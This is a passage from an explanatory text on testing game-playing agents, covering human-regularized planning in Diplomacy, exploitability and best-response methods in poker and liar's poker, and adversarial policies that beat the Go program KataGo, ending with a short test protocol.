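This is the logit formula from quantal response, with a precision of 1/*w* and extra weight on actions that people often choose. Suppose that in some position people attack a neighbour 10% of the time and support it 90% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than supporting. The agent attacks 23% of the time if *w* is 0.1 and almost always if *w* is 0.01. It never takes an action to which the imitation network assigns zero probability, however good that action is.

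The penalty can also represent limited computation. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) use the same measure for how far a robot can depart from its default behaviour to reach a better plan, and apply it to robots navigating around each other.

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), an agent that planned this way predicted human Diplomacy moves as accurately as the imitation network did and scored much higher. Bakhtin and colleagues then added self-play to build an agent called Diplodocus. It models the other players with a range of values of *w*, some very close to human play and others closer to maximising their payoff, but uses a low value for itself. It therefore predicts that others will follow human conventions, but is freer to choose the move with the highest payoff.

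Two versions of Diplodocus played a total of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. The table gives the average scores and the ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Seven equally good players would average about 14%.

| Agent | How it plays | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
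| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a range that includes weaker penalties | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to the imitation network | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is large compared with the errors, but Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't clearly separate BRBot from Diplodocus, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. In a larger test against a mixed group of agents, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The researchers' explanation is that the imitation network blunders more than people do, so a best response to it relies on mistakes people don't make.

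Starting self-play from human data wasn't enough either. An agent that started from the imitation network and then trained without a penalty scored 15% in the mixed group, and its moves became less human-like as training continued. A planner that has to cooperate with people therefore needs to keep the model of human play in its objective throughout training. If its partners are software agents, it would need records of how those agents play.

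## Testing a plan by searching for its best response

Once a planner has chosen a strategy, it can estimate how well that strategy does against the opponents it considered. An opponent it didn't consider might do much better against it. To look for one, the planner holds its own strategy fixed and searches for the opposing strategy that wins the most against it.

### Calculating exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, let *v* be the planner's average payoff in equilibrium, and let *u*(*σ*, *b*) be its average payoff when it plays strategy *σ* and the opponent plays *b*. The exploitability of *σ* is

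*v* − min<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*σ*, *b*)

The opponent's best response is the *b* that makes the planner's payoff lowest.

Suppose the planner plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 a round. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is therefore the best response, and because the equilibrium payoff is 0, the strategy's exploitability is 0.3 a round.

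In poker, one seat has an advantage, and in large versions of the game nobody knows exactly how much it is worth. If the players swap seats after each hand, the advantage cancels out. Exploitability is then a best-responding opponent's average winnings across the seats.

### Why winning matches isn't enough

The strategy above beats every opponent who plays paper less than a quarter of the time. It could win a tournament against such opponents and still lose 0.3 a round to someone who always plays paper.

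Real programs show the same gap. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated the exact exploitability of programs that played two-player limit Texas hold'em in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives some results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced opening bet) per hand. Always folding loses 750, as before.

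| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first in the competition and narrowly beat Hyperborean, but it was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO won a separate event that ranked programs by their total winnings against the field. It was designed to win more from weak opponents at the expense of being more exploitable, rather than to approximate an equilibrium. *DeepStack* (2017), which introduced a strong program for no-limit poker, calls the relationship between match results and exploitability in limit poker "indiscernible".

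### An exact best response in limit poker

The backward calculation that finds a best response to tit-for-tat also works against a known poker program, but it must account for the program's hidden cards. At each decision, it weights each hand the program might hold by how often the program would have played as it has so far with that hand, then picks the action with the highest average payoff.

A computer that processed three billion states a second would need about ten years to visit all 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states of limit hold'em. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of this work in four ways:

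- They followed only what an onlooker could see, such as the bets and the shared cards, and evaluated all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together at each point.
- At the end of a hand, they sorted the possible holdings by strength instead of comparing every pair, which made this step 7.7 times faster.
- They merged situations that differed only in which suit was which, making the game tree 21.5 times smaller.
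- They split the remaining work into 24,570 parts that separate processors could solve at the same time.

The calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. The result is exact apart from rounding, but the method doesn't extend to no-limit hold'em, whose competition version has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points.

### Looking one action ahead

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed local best response, a substitute for an exact best response that takes little computation. It plays ordinary hands against the program and uses the program's strategy to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand. Before each action, it assumes that nobody will bet after that action and chooses the one with the highest average payoff.

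Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, and the tester can either check or bet 10. If it has a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth 4. Suppose that the program would fold to the bet 60% of the time, and that the tester would beat the remaining hands only 20% of the time. Betting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4

so the tester bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four poker programs that had entered competitions, including those that came second and third in 2016. For each program, they found with 97.5% confidence that the best possible opponent would win more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, over four times what a player loses by always folding. In matches against one another, the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other.

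These figures are lower bounds. Local best response only makes legal moves, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response, but it may win much less. A true best response would win about 50 big blinds a hand against an opponent who always calls. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in any round, because it bet all its chips as soon as it was slightly ahead. It won 49 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. The same restriction raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind a hand.

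The method can also fail completely. Against one program that considered only a few bet sizes, the tester lost 536 when it used the same sizes, although an exact best response with those sizes would have won 90. When the tester could use 56 sizes, it won 2,403. A tester's loss is therefore not evidence that a program is safe. Lower bounds are also a poor way to rank programs, because the program with the lower figure may just have weaknesses that are harder to find.

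### Training an exploiter

Once the planner's strategy is fixed, only the opponent has decisions left to make. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that any single-agent learning method can then search for a best response. The result is an exploiter, a strategy trained to beat one particular opponent, here the planner.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Solly, their program that plays a small version of liar's poker. In the two-player game, each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either bidding on how many times a digit appears across both hands combined, such as "four 2s", or challenging the last bid. The final bidder wins 1 unit if the bid was right and loses 1 if it was wrong.

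Solly learned by playing billions of hands against itself. Dewey and colleagues then froze it and trained exploiters with a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network instead of a table. Each exploiter had a small network and trained for only a million moves.

| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings per 100 hands (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 19 ± 3 |
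| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 9 ± 3 |
| Expert human players | 100 | −4 ± 10 |
| Trained exploiter | 1,000 | −12 ± 3 |

Solly beat both language models but lost to the exploiter. The result against people is too noisy to show whether Solly was better or worse than them, or whether they found any of the weaknesses the exploiter used.

This is a lower bound too, because training may not find the best response. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger network and found no stronger exploiter, so network size is probably not the limit. A different learning method might still find one.

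### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no direct access to its parameters, and KataGo didn't change during training. Anyone who can run a copy of an opponent has this much access.

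The exploiter learned from games against KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first exploiter was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this exploiter lost all 1,000 games.

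They then trained another exploiter with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The exploiter got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

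The exploiter loses to amateurs and beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. A tournament against ordinary players would have revealed neither that weakness nor the exploiter's ability to use it. KataGo also failed to predict its losses, typically estimating its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo may be an unusual case, but Wang and colleagues cite work by Finbarr Timbers and others on a replica of AlphaZero, another self-taught game program. The exploiter in that work won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions a move.

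### Fixing one attack at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original exploiter won none of 50 games against a later version that searched only 32 positions a move. But after further training, the exploiter won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions a move.

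In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including a later version of this one, by training new exploiters against each. The table gives the exploiters' win rates when the defended program searched 65,536 positions a move.

| Defence | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new exploiters | 42% |
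| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

All three exploiters used variations on the ring attack. After nine rounds of training, the defended program beat every exploiter from the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as defending against known ones. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, but their experiments didn't reach that point.

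The defences made attacks harder. One attacking program, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

### Two solvers that look equally good

In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) tested a program for two-player Pokémon battles in which both sides choose their moves at the same time. Before each move, the program builds a table of estimated payoffs and solves it by counterfactual regret minimisation. This method repeatedly shifts towards actions that would have done better, and its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

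Yu also tried a solver without this property, in which each side separately favours the actions that have scored best so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. With ten times as many iterations, this version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the original, which is about even. It also did slightly better against a simple fixed opponent, winning 85.5% of games compared with the original's 78.5%.

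Yu then tested both versions against a local best response that had access to the program's move probabilities and hidden information. The table shows the local best response's win rate over 256 games, with a margin of error of about 5 to 6 percentage points.

| How the program chooses its move | Equilibrium solver | Other solver |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the most probable move | 77.7% | 74.6% |
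| Randomises, but favours probable moves more than the solver does | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Randomises with the solver's own probabilities | 49.6% | 83.6% |

The equilibrium solver made the program less exploitable only when the program randomised its moves. When it always took the most probable move, it was about as exploitable as the other version. A developer who turns off randomness to make a program consistent can therefore lose the benefit of computing an equilibrium.

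Yu's description of the program as unexploited at 49.6% is too strong, because the tester chose its replies using the program's own payoff estimates and so couldn't find weaknesses caused by errors in those estimates. A similar test of KataGo would probably have missed the ring attack, because KataGo's network misevaluated the positions involved. An exploiter trained on the actual results of games doesn't have this limitation.

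### Opponents with limited resources

Exploitability is defined against an opponent that knows the planner's whole strategy and can compute a best response to it. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without this knowledge could win the 135 they calculated for Hyperborean.

Tseng and colleagues suggest three other measures: how much computing it takes to train a winning exploiter, whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more during play, and whether an opponent can make the program commit losing blunders that a person would avoid.

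The computing time needed to train an attack is a reasonable guide to whether a limited opponent will discover a weakness, but a poor guide to whether an opponent can use one that somebody else has found. The ring attack took over 2,000 days of GPU time to find, but a Go expert on the research team learned it from the game records and, playing without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

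### Games that aren't zero-sum

When both players can gain from cooperating, an opponent's gain isn't necessarily the planner's loss, so exploitability can be misleading. The table compares three strategies from the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns 10 in equilibrium. The cautious cooperator is the earlier plan that cooperates until the opponent defects but always defects in round 10.

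| Planner's strategy | Exploitability | Planner's payoff if the opponent best-responds | Planner's lowest possible payoff | Planner's payoff with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 22 | 27 | 9 | 30 |
| Cautious cooperator | 20 | 25 | 9 | 32 |

Always defecting has a perfect exploitability score but earns far less than the other strategies in two of the three payoff columns. The opponent gains 22 against tit-for-tat mostly because both players cooperate, and the planner earns 17 more than it would in equilibrium.

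A planner in such a game can use the last three columns instead. It can find its payoff against a best-responding opponent by training an opponent to maximise the opponent's own payoff, then recording what the planner earns. It can find its lowest possible payoff by training an opponent to minimise the planner's payoff. Testing how well it cooperates requires partners it didn't train with, including people if it will have to work with them.

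With three or more players, a player's opponents can also help each other, even unintentionally. When Solly played two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suggest that the copies treated each other's bids as honest signals of their hands, which gave one of them an advantage. Testing Solly against one opponent at a time would not have revealed this.

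They also trained an exploiter to play against two copies of Solly, and it won about 0.25 units a round. Three copies of Solly would average 0 across the seats, so 0.25 estimates how much a player gains by abandoning Solly's strategy while the others keep it. Three players using Solly are in an approximate equilibrium with an epsilon of at least about 0.25. This estimate doesn't limit how much Solly could lose if both opponents changed their strategies.

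### A short test protocol

1. Freeze the version that will actually play, including its time limit and how it randomises. If it adapts during a match, include the rule it uses to adapt.
2. Try the search on a strategy with a known weakness. If the search finds much less than it should, improve it before testing the plan.
3. Compute an exact best response if the game is small enough. Otherwise, start with local best response, then train exploiters from several starting points and in every seat. If they are still improving when the budget runs out, the estimate is probably too low.
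4. Measure the best exploiter's winnings in new games, and report the margin of error, the computing cost and what the exploiter could see. If it loses on average, the search has failed, and the plan may still be weak.
5. Play the exploiter against ordinary opponents. If it beats the plan but loses to them, look through its games for a trick that others could copy.
6. After fixing a weakness, train new exploiters against the new version. If the old exploiter stops winning but a new one succeeds with a similar trick, the fix has blocked one attack without removing the weakness.
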